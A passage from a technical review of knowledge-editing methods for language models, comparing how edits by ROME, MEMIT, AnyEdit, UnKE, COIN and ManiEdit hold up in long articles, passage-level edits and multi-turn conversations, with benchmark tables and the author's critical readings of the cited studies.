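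Rosati and colleagues single out ROME and MEMIT for factual drift, but fine-tuning did about as badly on llama2-7b-chat. The editors that preserved the old facts mostly failed to install the new one. On CounterFact, MEND left factual consistency at 4.0 but raised edit consistency only to 1.6, while IKE scored 3.8 and 2.5, respectively. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT all scored at least 5.5 for the edit and at most 1.6 for the old facts. Rosati and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two measures, but these averages look a lot like a trade-off, and the scoring of consequences such as "Italy" probably contributes to it. The drop in factual consistency also appeared with GPT-3.5 as the judge. On the same model and the subject's article, ROME scored 3.3, compared with 5.7 without an edit.

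*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tests for this kind of damage without generating articles. It measures how an edit changes the model's representations and outputs across a controlled set of related meanings, and finds drift that ordinary test prompts miss.

### Good short scores, poor articles

Rosati and colleagues also ran the usual short tests on the edited models. Setting the CounterFact results side by side gives some of the most direct evidence on persistence in the study:

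| Editor | GPT-J: short edit success (%) | GPT-J: edit consistency in article (1–7) | llama2-7b-chat: short edit success (%) | llama2-7b-chat: edit consistency in article (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 1.1 | – | 1.2 |
| FT | 1 | 1.1 | 31 | 5.9 |
| IKE | 92 | 1.4 | 22 | 2.5 |
| MEND | 91 | 1.3 | 49 | 1.6 |
| ROME | 84 | 2.8 | 97 | 5.6 |
| MEMIT | 78 | 1.8 | 98 | 5.5 |

On GPT-J, MEND passed the short test 91 percent of the time, but its articles were hardly more consistent with the edit than those of the unedited model. IKE's results were similar. Fine-tuning on llama2-7b-chat had a success rate of only 31 percent on the short test, but its articles had the highest edit consistency of all. However, their naturalness score was 3.6, compared with 6.9 for the unedited model, and some of them repeated the new answer wherever a noun would fit.

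The short tests follow a procedure that relies on teacher forcing, as Yang and colleagues point out, but this probably explains little of the gap because most CounterFact targets are very short, which leaves little room for partial credit. Random sampling is a better candidate. Rosati and colleagues generated the articles at a temperature of 0.9, so a model that gives "Rome" a probability of 50 percent can pass a short test and still write "Paris" in many articles. However, they had first tried greedy decoding and report much worse scores with it.

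The type of model probably matters more. GPT-J was never trained to follow instructions such as "write an article", so it may leave out the listed city. An article that doesn't mention the tower's location gives no sign that the edit is true, and a low score doesn't distinguish it from an article that puts the tower back in Paris.

Most of these failures can't strictly be reversions. Rosati and colleagues checked whether each model had treated the original answer as true before the edit. On CounterFact, GPT-J had done so for only 8 percent of the edits and llama2-7b-chat for 18 percent. In the other cases, the edit added a fact about a subject the model knew little about, so there was no stored original answer to return to. Edits that replaced a known fact scored slightly lower on edit consistency than edits that added a new one, which is at least the direction reversion would predict.

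Across individual edits, the short tests predicted very little. Edit consistency had a Spearman correlation of 0.10 with short edit success, 0.13 with generalization, and 0.17 with both locality and portability. For factual and internal consistency, all correlations were between −0.08 and 0.05. The result for internal consistency means little, because human raters can't agree on that measure, which makes it unlikely to correlate with anything. Raters agreed most on edit consistency, so its weak correlation with edit success is much stronger evidence that the short tests predict little.

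Locality scores can stay high when factual consistency is poor, because locality questions concern facts unrelated to the edit. After ROME edits on CounterFact, llama2-7b-chat scored 94 percent on short locality questions, even though the facts in its articles had drifted badly. For example, a question about the Louvre can't detect that the model now names a different architect for the Eiffel Tower.

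### How the articles go wrong

For their error analysis, Rosati and colleagues read 200 articles, the 20 lowest-rated for each editor on GPT-J and llama2-7b-chat. This sample shows what kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are.

Entity drift occurs when an article keeps the edited fact but loses track of its subject. After a MEMIT edit that moves Milan to Japan, one article opens by calling Milan the capital and largest city of Japan, then describes the legislature and governor of Tokyo and remains about Tokyo from there on. An automatic check for the word "Japan" would pass this article. Another article starts with the Marathon Oil Tower in Boston, turns to an "Empire Building" and ends up describing a huge white cat on the second floor.

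Sometimes the subject's name changes within an article. In an article about the actor Alain Delon, "Delon" becomes "Deloy" and then "Deloyg". After a ROME edit, an article describes the composer Benedetto Marcello as a jazz musician whose parents are called Jazz, and gives his family name as "Benedetto Jazz".

An edit can also cause a model to write about a different person with the same name. After one edit changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model's article about him described a Russian-born cosplayer from 1985. The linked article, about the writer Benoîte Groult, still described Guimard as her fellow intellectual. The edit would count as a success if the model were tested only with a one-line question about Guimard's birthplace.

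Self-contradiction is the error closest to what is usually meant by reversion. One article attributes the iPod to Nintendo, as the edit requires, but the next sentence says that Apple developed it, so the original answer returned without a long stretch of text in between. In another article, an in-context edit puts the Dawa River in Malta, and the text gives it a course through Valletta but then makes it a tributary of the Jubba, which flows through Somalia. The model has kept a fact that only makes sense if the river is in Africa, although the article doesn't name the original country.

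Other articles change much more than the edit requires. After an edit moved the Finnish band Barren Earth to Sydney, the article also listed new members and a different subgenre. After another gave the actress Jeanne Moreau a Polish birthplace, an article about her teacher described the teacher as Polish too. GPT-4 instead contradicted itself between articles. When told that the Econlockhatchee River in Florida flows into the Wadbilliga, it rejected the claim in the first article because the Wadbilliga is in Australia, but accepted it in the linked article.

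*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers a possible common cause for drift and reversion. Earlier work had found that edited models attend too much to certain parts of their input, and had blamed this for damage to unrelated facts and for the return of original answers under adversarial prompts. The paper argues that ROME and MEMIT edits work through this over-attention and do not erase the original knowledge. If so, an article could easily mix edited and original knowledge, with the edit dominating at the subject's name and the old knowledge filling in the rest. This is an inference from the mechanism, as LEME did not examine the models' internals.

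### What later studies added

*AlphaEdit* (2024) reuses the protocol directly. Its null-space method beats MEMIT on all three kinds of consistency. On GPT-J, it scores 3.34 for edit consistency against MEMIT's 2.11, 3.80 against 2.02 for factual consistency, and 5.42 against 3.84 for internal consistency. The first two MEMIT scores are almost the same as those of Rosati and colleagues, who got 2.1 and 2.0 for the subject's article, but the third is much lower than theirs, so the set-ups must differ somewhere. AlphaEdit's edit consistency of 3.34 on a seven-point scale is modest compared with its 99.75 percent success on short CounterFact questions with GPT-J in the same paper.

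The paper also prints sample texts from models after many edits, including one that moves Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. The text from the model edited with MEMIT degenerates into repeating "Mediterranean". The AlphaEdit text is readable and keeps Romania as the location, but it makes a factual error by naming Bari, an Italian city, as the Romanian capital.

*ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses step-by-step instructions instead of articles. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one question is how a traveler from China can visit it. In the first version of the test, GPT-4 writes an answer based on the old fact, and the researchers cut it off just before "Paris" first appears, for example after "Buy a flight ticket to". They then check whether the edited model prefers "Rome" or "Paris" as the next word. On Llama-3-8B, ROME's score fell from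 99.95 percent on the bare question to 90.2 percent on this test, and MEMIT's fell from 98.6 to 58.9 percent. The score for simply stating the new fact in the prompt fell from 92.3 to 77.0 percent. On GPT-J, MEND's score fell from 97.3 to 23.4 percent, only a little above the unedited model's 16.1 percent, which is consistent with its poor results in LEME. Length is probably not the main reason for these drops, because the added text is only a few lines long and the question also approaches the fact indirectly.

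In the second version, the model writes its own instructions and GPT-4 grades them. Agreement with the edit averaged 4.32 out of 7 for ROME, 3.67 for MEMIT and 4.35 for the prompt, compared with 2.48 without an edit. A text that mentions neither answer gets 3 points under the grading rules, and MEMIT's average is not much higher.

A separate consistency grade can be used to estimate roughly how often a text contains both answers. A text gets 1 point if both appear and the reader can't tell which one it relies on, and 7 points if only one or neither appears. If GPT-4 gave only those two grades, ROME's average of 6.57 means about 7 percent of its texts mixed the answers. When the fact was stated in the prompt instead, the average was 6.05, which implies about 16 percent. An in-context edit like this leaves the original answer in the parameters, so more mixing would be expected.

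Three human annotators agreed on this consistency grade no better than chance (alpha −0.09), much as in LEME. Alpha overstates their disagreement here, because when almost every text gets a 7, it can be near zero even if the raters nearly always give the same mark. LEME's ratings for internal consistency were also bunched near the top. ScEdit's best correlation between the next-word test and agreement with the edit in the full text was 0.17, no stronger than LEME's. But ScEdit's instructions are shorter than LEME's articles, with at most nine steps of fewer than eight words each, so its results are not evidence about longer texts.

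Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe their test in *DocMEdit* as document-level. They edit a model with facts added to the introductions of Wikipedia pages between November 2023 and November 2024, then give it the old introduction and ask for the updated one. The dataset has 37,990 such tasks, with an average of 2.78 new facts each. The average target length is 868. The unit appears to be characters, since the same comparison gives CounterFact's one-word answers an average length of 6.65, so a typical document would be about 150 words long.

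The weight edits did badly. On Llama 2, MEMIT scored 2.5 out of 100 for including each new fact's entities in the text, and fine-tuning scored 7.2. A system that retrieves the facts and puts them in the prompt scored 23.9. For keeping the entities in parts of the text that should not change, the unedited model scored 55.4, the retrieval system 49.2 and MEMIT 34.9. The unedited model therefore already lost many of the entities it should have kept, and MEMIT lost more.

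These figures depend on the models being old and small. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored between 45 and 56 for the new entities and between 88 and 93 for the unchanged ones when given retrieved facts. Zeng and colleagues didn't test weight edits on it, so it is still unknown whether ROME's drift would shrink in a strong current model. LEME's experiments with weight edits used models with at most seven billion parameters.

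Zeng and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand and found that 78.4 percent were unsupported additions and only 8.6 percent were ignored updates. With Llama 2, fine-tuning and MEMIT lowered the scores even for the shortest texts, and almost every method failed on the longest. These results don't isolate the effect of length, because longer introductions probably contain more new facts, and more facts per document also lowered the scores.

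None of these studies records where in the output an edit fails. LEME gives each article one mark for the edit, wherever the failure occurs. Its annotators highlighted 1,985 sentences as evidence for or against a claim, and the positions of those sentences could show whether support for the edit fades later in an article. Rosati and colleagues used the sentences only to train the classifier.

*AnyEdit* (2025) gives some reason to expect edits to fade. It argues that a change made at a single input token has less and less influence on the output once the output exceeds about 100 tokens. The printed LEME failures don't clearly follow that pattern, since the model attributes the iPod to Apple again after one sentence and changes Milan to Tokyo almost as quickly. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that recall gets much worse for facts that come later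 in the text used for the edit, not in the text that the model writes. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) likewise uses "long-form" to describe the edit itself, for biographies in which the target is a long statement that the model should reproduce.

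## Edits that are themselves long passages

Sometimes the new knowledge is a whole paragraph, such as a revised biography or an updated entry in a manual. The edit target can then be up to several hundred tokens long, and a user may ask about a detail near its end. The model may start to recite the passage but diverge from it partway through. It may also recite the passage perfectly and still fail to answer a simple question about the last sentence.

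### Why one edited token loses its hold

ROME and its successors search for one vector at a single token of the prompt. If $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the target passage and $h$ the hidden state of that token, they look for the change

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\hat\delta}\big(-\log P_{f(h+\hat\delta)}[Y\mid X]\big)$$

If $Y$ is "Rome", this change has to determine one token, but if $Y$ is a 200-token biography, the same vector has to steer all 200, even though attention between tokens tends to weaken with distance and the last sentences follow a lot of other text.

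*AnyEdit* measures the effect of target length with MEMIT on Llama3-8B-Instruct. It cuts the same texts off at different lengths, so the longer targets aren't about harder subjects. It then uses causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to find where a model recalls a fact, to measure how much disturbing the prompt shifts the target's probability. With longer targets, the shift was smaller and the edit worked less often. The paper puts the limit of existing methods at about 100 tokens, but on its own collection of poems, code, news and worked problems, MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse after only 30.

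Proposition 1 of the paper turns this into an upper bound. For $N$ edits, the efficacy of single-token editing is at most

$$\eta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sign}\Big(P_{f(h+\delta)}[Y_i\mid X_i]-\max_{Y'\neq Y_i}P_{f(h+\delta)}[Y'\mid X_i]\Big)$$

Even the best change $\delta$ succeeds only if it makes the entire target passage more probable than any other text the model could write. Each success counts $+1$, each failure counts $-1$, and $\eta$ is the average. The formula does little more than define success and doesn't include the length of $Y$, so the claim that the bound falls for longer passages rests on the tracing experiment. Simple arithmetic is consistent with that claim. If a model got each token right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would recite a five-token target correctly in 95 percent of cases and a 100-token target in 37 percent.

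One of the paper's sample outputs shows an edit failing partway through. The target is a worked solution to a logarithm problem that reaches the wrong answer, 3/8. After editing with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not follow the target. It solved the problem differently and got the correct answer, 6. After editing with UnKE, a method described below, the model copied the opening of the false solution almost word for word, but diverged from it after a few lines and finished with $x^2$.

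### Editing chunk by chunk

AnyEdit's remedy is to edit at several tokens, one after another, so that no single change has to steer the whole passage. For a 100-token biography and chunks of 40 tokens, it works like this:

1. Cut the passage $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, Y_2, Y_3$ of 40, 40 and 20 tokens. The editor can also cut at sentence boundaries.
2. For each chunk, choose the last token before it begins. For $Y_1$ this is the end of the question, and for $Y_2$ it is the end of $Y_1$.
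3. Take the chunks in order. Give the model the question and all earlier chunks, and search for the change to the chosen token's hidden state that makes the next chunk most probable:

$$\delta_k=\arg\min_{\hat\delta}\big(-\log P_{f(h_k+\hat\delta)}[Y_k\mid X,Y_1,\dots,Y_{k-1}]\big)$$

4. Collect the resulting keys and values for all the chunks and write them into the weights together.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, add the detail that the earlier changes stay active while the editor works on the next chunk. For the last step, AnyEdit can use MEMIT's least-squares update. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, those of $V_1$ the values they should produce, and $K_0$ holds keys from ordinary text, the new matrix is

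$$\hat W=W+(V_1-WK_1)K_1^{\top}\big(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

The paper justifies the procedure with the chain rule of mutual information, which splits the dependence between question and passage into one term per chunk. The derivation then drops a term for how much the earlier chunks already determine the next one, which gives each chunk a separate objective. The theory therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

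UnKE, an earlier method, edits at a single token, the last one in the question. *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that ROME and MEMIT, which also edit at a single token, use the end of the subject's name, where the hidden state can't contain anything from the words that follow. UnKE finds the hidden state after layer 7 that makes the model produce the passage, then trains all of layer 7, including its attention, to output that state. Two further loss terms keep the layer's output unchanged for ordinary text and for the earlier tokens of the question. Without the term for the earlier tokens, the similarity between the model's answer and the passage fell from 99.6 to 21.2 out of 100.

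Deng and colleagues also built the usual test set, UnKEBench. It has 1,000 false passages, each with a question that asks for the whole passage, a rewording of that question, and several sub-questions about details. Two scores recur in this literature. ROUGE-L measures the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and BERT score compares their meaning through embeddings. These are the ROUGE-L scores that *AnyEdit* reports for Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a fresh copy of the model for each passage:

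| Editor | Original question | Reworded question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 25.9 | 20.7 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 37.9 |
| MEMIT in chunks | 93.0 | 85.9 | 41.7 |
| UnKE in chunks | 99.7 | 85.8 | 41.5 |

Chunking greatly improved MEMIT's results and raised its average time per edit only from 16.4 to 21.1 seconds. But UnKE did just as well on the original question without chunks, although it also optimizes one hidden state for the whole passage. Editing the hidden state of one well-chosen token can therefore produce a passage of this length if the editor can also retrain a whole layer. The barrier in Proposition 1 must arise at longer lengths than MEMIT's results suggest. UnKE's scores did fall on the longest targets in AnyEdit's own collection, which run to 458 tokens, while AnyEdit's stayed steady.

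The last column matters more for a user who asks about one detail. ROUGE-L penalizes a model that answers a short question with a full sentence, so a score of 41.7 doesn't mean that 41.7 percent of the answers were right. Deng and colleagues scored the factual accuracy of the answers instead, on Llama2-7B-Chat. UnKE got 42.5 out of 100, even though the same edited models recited the passages almost perfectly. With the passage in the prompt and no edit, the model got 94.6, so it was able to answer the questions. Deng and colleagues call the prompt version akin to "cheating" because it leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged. That is a fair objection to counting it as editing, but the gap in accuracy remains.

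### Facts that need the sentences before them

A simpler way to install a passage is to fine-tune the model to predict each next token of the text, as in pretraining. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* tests this on 975 passages from the AKEW benchmark, where the questions about each passage follow the order of the answers in it. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both recalled facts less well the later they appeared in the passage, under all three kinds of fine-tuning tested. Between the first position and those after the sixth, BERT scores fell by up to 38.3 percent and ROUGE scores by up to 56.0 percent.

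The paper's explanation is context reliance. Next-token training raises the probability of each token given everything before it, so the model learns a late fact as the continuation of particular sentences. Suppose we fine-tune a model on this false biography:

> Gustave Eiffel was a French engineer. In 1885 he moved his company to Italy. He won a competition there to build the centerpiece of a world's fair. The tower he built for it stands in Rome.

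The model learns to write "Rome" after text that mentions Italy and a competition. If a user pastes in the first three sentences and starts the fourth, the model continues with "Rome". If the user asks only where Gustave Eiffel's tower stands, the prompt mentions neither Italy nor the competition, and the model may answer "Paris".

A theorem in the paper shows how one step of gradient descent can produce this. It uses a simplified one-layer transformer that attends to only two tokens, a relevant one (here "tower") and a context one (here "Italy"). Let $\rho$ be the attention on "Italy" divided by the attention on "tower", and $\eta$ the learning rate. Before the edit, "tower" favors Paris with a strength that the theorem sets to about $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. After one update, the scores for the two answers are approximately:

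| Tokens in the prompt | Score for Rome | Score for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| "tower" and "Italy" | $\eta$ | $1/(1+\rho^2)$ |
| "tower" only | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ |

With equal attention on both tokens and $\eta=0.8$, Rome outscores Paris 0.80 to 0.50 when both tokens are present. Without "Italy", Paris outscores Rome 0.71 to 0.57. The update attached Rome partly to each token, so Rome's score falls when "Italy" is removed, while Paris's rises because "tower" now has all of the attention. This is reversion in the strict sense, because the model returns the old answer even though the new one is in the weights.

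The theorem assumes that the learning rate $\eta$ lies between $1/(1+\rho^2)$ and 1. By its formulas, a learning rate of 1.2 would make Rome the top answer even without "Italy". One gradient step can therefore cause context reliance but doesn't have to, so the paper goes too far in calling the problem an inherent consequence of gradient-based optimization. Real fine-tuning also takes many steps through many layers, although increasing the number of steps from 10 to 30 didn't remove the decline.

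The most direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers compared the probability of the correct answer with and without the original preceding sentences, after making sure that those sentences didn't contain the answer. For later facts, the probability fell when the sentences were missing and recovered almost completely when they were restored. An unedited model given the same sentences would be a useful control, because the sentences could make the answer easier to guess without stating it. In the Eiffel biography, a model not edited with the passage might still give Rome a higher probability after reading about Italy.

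Some edited models' answers also show how closely the new facts are tied to the passage's wording. One passage says that the biologist Kalevi Kull was born in Florentia on May 16, 1952, and its next sentence begins "According to his birth certificate". When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for Kull's birth date, it began with the birth certificate, repeated itself, and hadn't given the date by the end of the printed excerpt.

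### Position or difficulty

Later sentences may simply contain harder facts. An encyclopedia article tends to start with who made a film and when, and leave the complicated parts for later. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, separated the two explanations by moving the same sentence around. They took the first sentence of each Wikipedia article, inserted it at the second, third, fourth or fifth position, trained a separate Llama-2 model on each version, and asked the same questions every time. Accuracy fell sharply when the sentence moved away from the start, so position matters by itself. (This is position in the training text, which is a different problem from finding a fact in the middle of a long prompt.)

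The models had memorized the articles almost perfectly, with a perplexity of about 1.00, meaning they gave nearly all the probability to the correct next token. But when Saito and colleagues tested the moved sentence without the text before it, its perplexity was higher the later it had appeared in the article during training. This test, which involved no question answering, supports the idea that the models relied on the preceding text to recall the sentence.

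On the unaltered articles, the seven-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 40.9 percent of questions about the first sentence, 6.3 percent about the second, and between 8.1 and 11.7 percent about later sentences. If reliance grew steadily with the amount of preceding text, we would expect accuracy to decline gradually instead of dropping sharply after the first sentence. Saito and colleagues suspect that the later facts are also harder, which would help explain the drop.

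Larger models have this problem too. In the context-reliance experiments, which tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the decline was steeper in larger models. Saito and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model fell from 65.3 percent on the first sentence to 22.8 percent on the sixth and later ones. Their small model fell from 40.9 to 10.7 percent, which is fewer points but a larger share of its starting score. The decline in larger models may therefore look steeper partly because they do so well on the first sentence.

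### Training that loosens the tie

In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, splitting the passage into separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but greatly reduced recall of early ones, and recall still declined across the passage. One likely reason is that a sentence such as "There he won a competition" conveys little without its context. Training on paraphrases lowered recall at every position.

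The paper's own method, COIN, trains the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the whole text. For a passage of $T$ tokens and a window of $k$, it adds this term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L_{align}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. Another term discourages changes to the layer's output on ordinary text. COIN reduced the decline in ROUGE between the first and last positions from 41.8 to 22.9 percent, and the decline in BERT score from 30.5 to 19.1 percent. On UnKEBench's sub-questions, Llama3-8B-Instruct had a ROUGE-L score of 44.5 with COIN, compared with 36.0 with ordinary fine-tuning.

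Much of the decline therefore remains, and the paper suggests that the fixed window causes it. The Eiffel biography shows how it could. COIN uses a window of five tokens for chat models, so if each word is one token, the model has to predict "Rome" from "built for it stands in", which mentions neither Eiffel nor the tower. A longer window would include them, but it would also let the model rely on more of the passage.

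In the same comparison, AnyEdit scored 13.6 and UnKE 17.1 on the sub-questions, no better than the unedited model's 17.5. The paper attributes this to both methods attaching the passage to one constructed question, so other questions don't retrieve it. These scores are far below the 40 or so in AnyEdit's own paper, which gives no sub-question score for an unedited model. The two set-ups must differ in how they prompt or score, but in both, a model recites a passage much better than it answers questions about it.

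Saito and colleagues had more success with a cruder method, replacing some of the input tokens with random ones during training while still requiring the model to predict the original text. This kept the model from depending too much on any particular earlier word. Average accuracy across positions rose from 14.9 to 30.4 percent for the smallest model and from 31.7 to 46.2 percent for the largest. Training on rephrased articles also raised the smallest model's accuracy, from 14.9 to 21.9 percent, which conflicts with the result for paraphrases above. Saito and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on thousands of articles and questions, whereas the standard fine-tuning setting in the context-reliance experiments allowed at most 25 steps, so the model in those experiments may have had too little time to benefit from the variety. Synthetic document fine-tuning adds much more variety by presenting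 the same fact in thousands of documents with different openings.

The best of Saito and colleagues' models without extra rephrasing answered 50.8 percent of the questions correctly, as judged by ChatGPT. A seven-billion-parameter model that could read the article while answering got 90.6 percent.

### Hundreds of passages in one model

AnyEdit and UnKE earned their high scores on models that the researchers restored after every passage. In practice, updates accumulate. Liu and colleagues therefore made 500 passage edits one after another in the same model. Their method, ManiEdit, edits chunk by chunk like AnyEdit but chooses the boundaries differently. For each token's key $k$, it computes a leverage score

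$$S(k)=k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}k$$

where $\Sigma$ summarizes the keys of ordinary text, much like the matrix $C$ in ROME. A key unlike the common ones has a high score. The smallest disturbance to ordinary text that can change the layer's output at $k$ by a vector $R$ is $\|R\|^2/S(k)$, so edits at unusual keys do less harm. ManiEdit cuts the passage at those keys. It also keeps track of the keys that earlier edits used and steers new updates away from them, which reduced a measure of interference between edits by a factor of about 30.

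*AnyEdit++* (2026), a successor to AnyEdit, starts a new chunk where the text becomes surprising. MOSE is an editor designed for long series of edits. Liu and colleagues measured the following on UnKEBench after 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Editor | BERT score, original question | ROUGE-L, original question | ROUGE-L, sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 9.5 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| AnyEdit | 9.8 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
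| AnyEdit++ | 21.9 | 13.2 | – |
| MOSE | 75.1 | 31.7 | 27.4 |
| ManiEdit | 76.6 | 39.4 | 32.0 |

AnyEdit had a ROUGE-L score of 94.9 on this model and benchmark when each passage was edited into a fresh copy of the model. General damage to the model explains the drop to 15.9 more than forgetting of the passages does. After 100 AnyEdit edits, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 70.4 to 9.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. After 500 ManiEdit edits, it was still 64.9 percent.

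ManiEdit's recall is modest, however. In AnyEdit's paper, unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already had a BERT score of 64.2 and a ROUGE-L score of 25.9 on these questions, because a plausible guess about a journalist's career resembles the target. If the two papers' scores are comparable, 500 ManiEdit edits add about 12 points to the BERT score and 14 to the ROUGE-L score. For the sub-questions, the best available baseline is three editors that leave the original weights unchanged (SERAC, GRACE and MELO). They scored between 24 and 25, probably close to the unedited model's score, while ManiEdit scored 32.0.

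ManiEdit holds up as edits accumulate. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, its ROUGE-L score fell only from 37.3 to 35.0 as the number of edits rose from 500 to 1,000, while MOSE fell from 31.8 to 20.6. However, MOSE outscored ManiEdit 44.4 to 32.7 on the sub-questions in the part of AKEW designed for multi-step reasoning, also on Llama3. Liu and colleagues don't break their results down by position in the passage, so ManiEdit may still be much worse at recalling the end of a passage than the beginning.

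### What carries over to single-fact edits

AnyEdit's 100-token limit is a weaker reason to expect single-fact edits to fade than it seems. The limit concerns a 100-token target that depends entirely on a change at one place in the prompt. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome has a one-token target, and the altered matrix applies wherever the tower's name appears, so the edit can act again if the model names the tower later in a long article. The limit might still matter where the text says only "the tower" or "the city", since the model then has to attend to an earlier mention, but the tracing experiment doesn't cover that case.

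The findings on context reliance are also hard to apply directly to long documents and conversations. The experiments remove text that was present during the edit, whereas a document or conversation adds text that was absent. Both changes alter the overall representation from which the model predicts the answer, so an edit trained on a bare prompt could plausibly weaken when other text precedes that prompt. In an extreme example, GRACE lost nearly all of its score when Yang and colleagues added a one-line instruction. ROME has some protection because it averages its key over random openings. None of the experiments in this section put unrelated text before the question.

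Breaking a passage into single facts and editing those can work worse than fine-tuning on the whole passage. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* tested this approach with AlphaEdit under very favorable conditions, turning the test questions themselves into the triples to edit. On UnKEBench with Llama3-8B-Instruct, it scored 31.6, compared with 36.0 for plain fine-tuning on the passage. The paper attributes the low score to conflicts between related facts that the editor changes independently. A more specific cause may be that these editors take the key from the end of the subject's name. All the facts about Kalevi Kull therefore have nearly the same key but need different values, and a single matrix can't give one key several values at once.

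## An edited chatbot in conversation and after long dialogue histories

Chatbot users often ask about an edited fact only after several other questions, so an edit has to work with a conversation already in the context. Ma and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two experiments. In one, an edited model chats live with a simulated user, and in the other it receives a fixed text or dialogue before the question. They used Llama 2 chat models from 2023, so the exact percentages are of little use for judging current chatbots. The comparisons between editing methods and between kinds of preceding text are more useful.

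### Fifty live conversations

The live experiment starts from the idea that facts overlap. Let $S(k)$ be the set of inputs that a fact $k$ bears on. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that every edited fact $k_1$ shares some of its inputs with another fact $k_2$:

$$\forall k_1=(s,r,o\rightarrow o^*),\ \exists k_2:\quad S(k_1)\cap S(k_2)\neq\varnothing$$

If $k_1$ is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, $k_2$ could be that Paris hosted the 1889 World's Fair, for which Eiffel's company built the tower. A question about the tower's role at the fair draws on both facts, which conflict.

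To look for such conflicts, Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to install false facts in Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time, and studied 50 successful edits. GPT-4 then chatted with each edited model for up to five rounds. Its instructions included an example in which an edit changes Jordan from a basketball player to a baseball player. In this example, GPT-4 first asks what Jordan is famous for. If the model still gives the original answer, GPT-4 reports a failed edit and stops. Otherwise it asks about related matters, such as whether the model has heard of the king of basketball, and finally asks again which of the two sports Jordan played. Human annotators marked hallucinations and confusion about the edited fact in the transcripts.

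In 19 of the 50 conversations (38 percent), the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the original one. These are reversions in the strict sense because the edit had worked at the start. In another 22 percent, the model took back the new answer without settling on either the new or the original one. The annotators found no confusion in 36 percent. These shares add up to 96 percent, which leaves two conversations unaccounted for.

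One of the edits makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, which Stephen King wrote. When the simulated user asks about Dawkins's profession, the model correctly answers that he is a biologist, but then contradicts its earlier answer about the novel. The two claims don't strictly conflict, since a biologist can write a novel, but the model fails to keep both. Correct edits can fail in the same way. In one printed conversation, an edit had replaced an outdated fact with the current one, but the outdated fact came back after several turns.

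Clear hallucinations appeared in 78 percent of the conversations. In 16 percent, the model said something real was fictional. For example, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by Elizabeth Banks. In another conversation, it said the United Kingdom shares a border with China across the Pacific.

Hallucinations appeared in 78 percent of conversations whether or not the model was confused about the edited fact (25 of the 32 confused conversations and 14 of the 18 others). The count of 14 follows from the 8 percent of conversations that had neither problem, which must mean four of all 50 because 8 percent of 18 isn't a whole number. These counts don't support Ma and colleagues' suggestion that the model invents things to support its confusion or to avoid answering. Either Llama-2-7B-chat hallucinates this often anyway, or the edit damaged it in a way that has little to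 do with confusion about the edited fact.

Running the same 50 conversations with the unedited model would have shown whether editing was responsible, but Ma and colleagues show only one, the *Misery* conversation. In it, the unedited model keeps the correct answer when challenged. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight unedited models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on coding, database, action and math tasks. Spreading the same task over several turns lowered average accuracy by 36.3 percentage points, and adding a neutral clarification that left the task unchanged lowered it by another 4.4. These tasks require a model to combine instructions from different turns, so the figures don't apply to recalling a fact. They do show that a conversation can lower accuracy without any edit, which is why the other 49 comparisons are needed.

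The test was also demanding because GPT-4, which played the user, had instructions to induce conflicts. The sample question about the king of basketball hints at the original answer, and the closing question names both sports. In Gu and colleagues' work, a model returned to "New Gods" merely because a multiple-choice question listed it, so some of the 19 reversions may have the same cause. The 38 percent figure is best read as the reversion rate with a user who is looking for contradictions. With only 50 conversations, sampling error alone would allow a rate from about 26 to 52 percent.

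### The same question after a fixed history

The other experiment replaces the live user with a prepared history placed before the question. Ma and colleagues wrote a history for each of the first 2,000 edits in CounterFact. One example edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. Its history can be the dictionary's Wikipedia profile, about 300 words long and without the word "Persian", or a simulated dialogue based on that profile. The dialogues have three to five turns, each with about 20 words from the user and 60 from the assistant. In some versions, Ma and colleagues added unrelated material by putting the profile of a randomly chosen subject before the related one, or by inserting an exchange about a topic such as a hotel booking into the dialogue. The model then has to complete "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is" or, in a harder version, "The language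 of it is".

The edited model generates freely, and an answer is correct if its first sentence contains the edit target. These are the accuracies on Llama-2-7B-chat, in percent:

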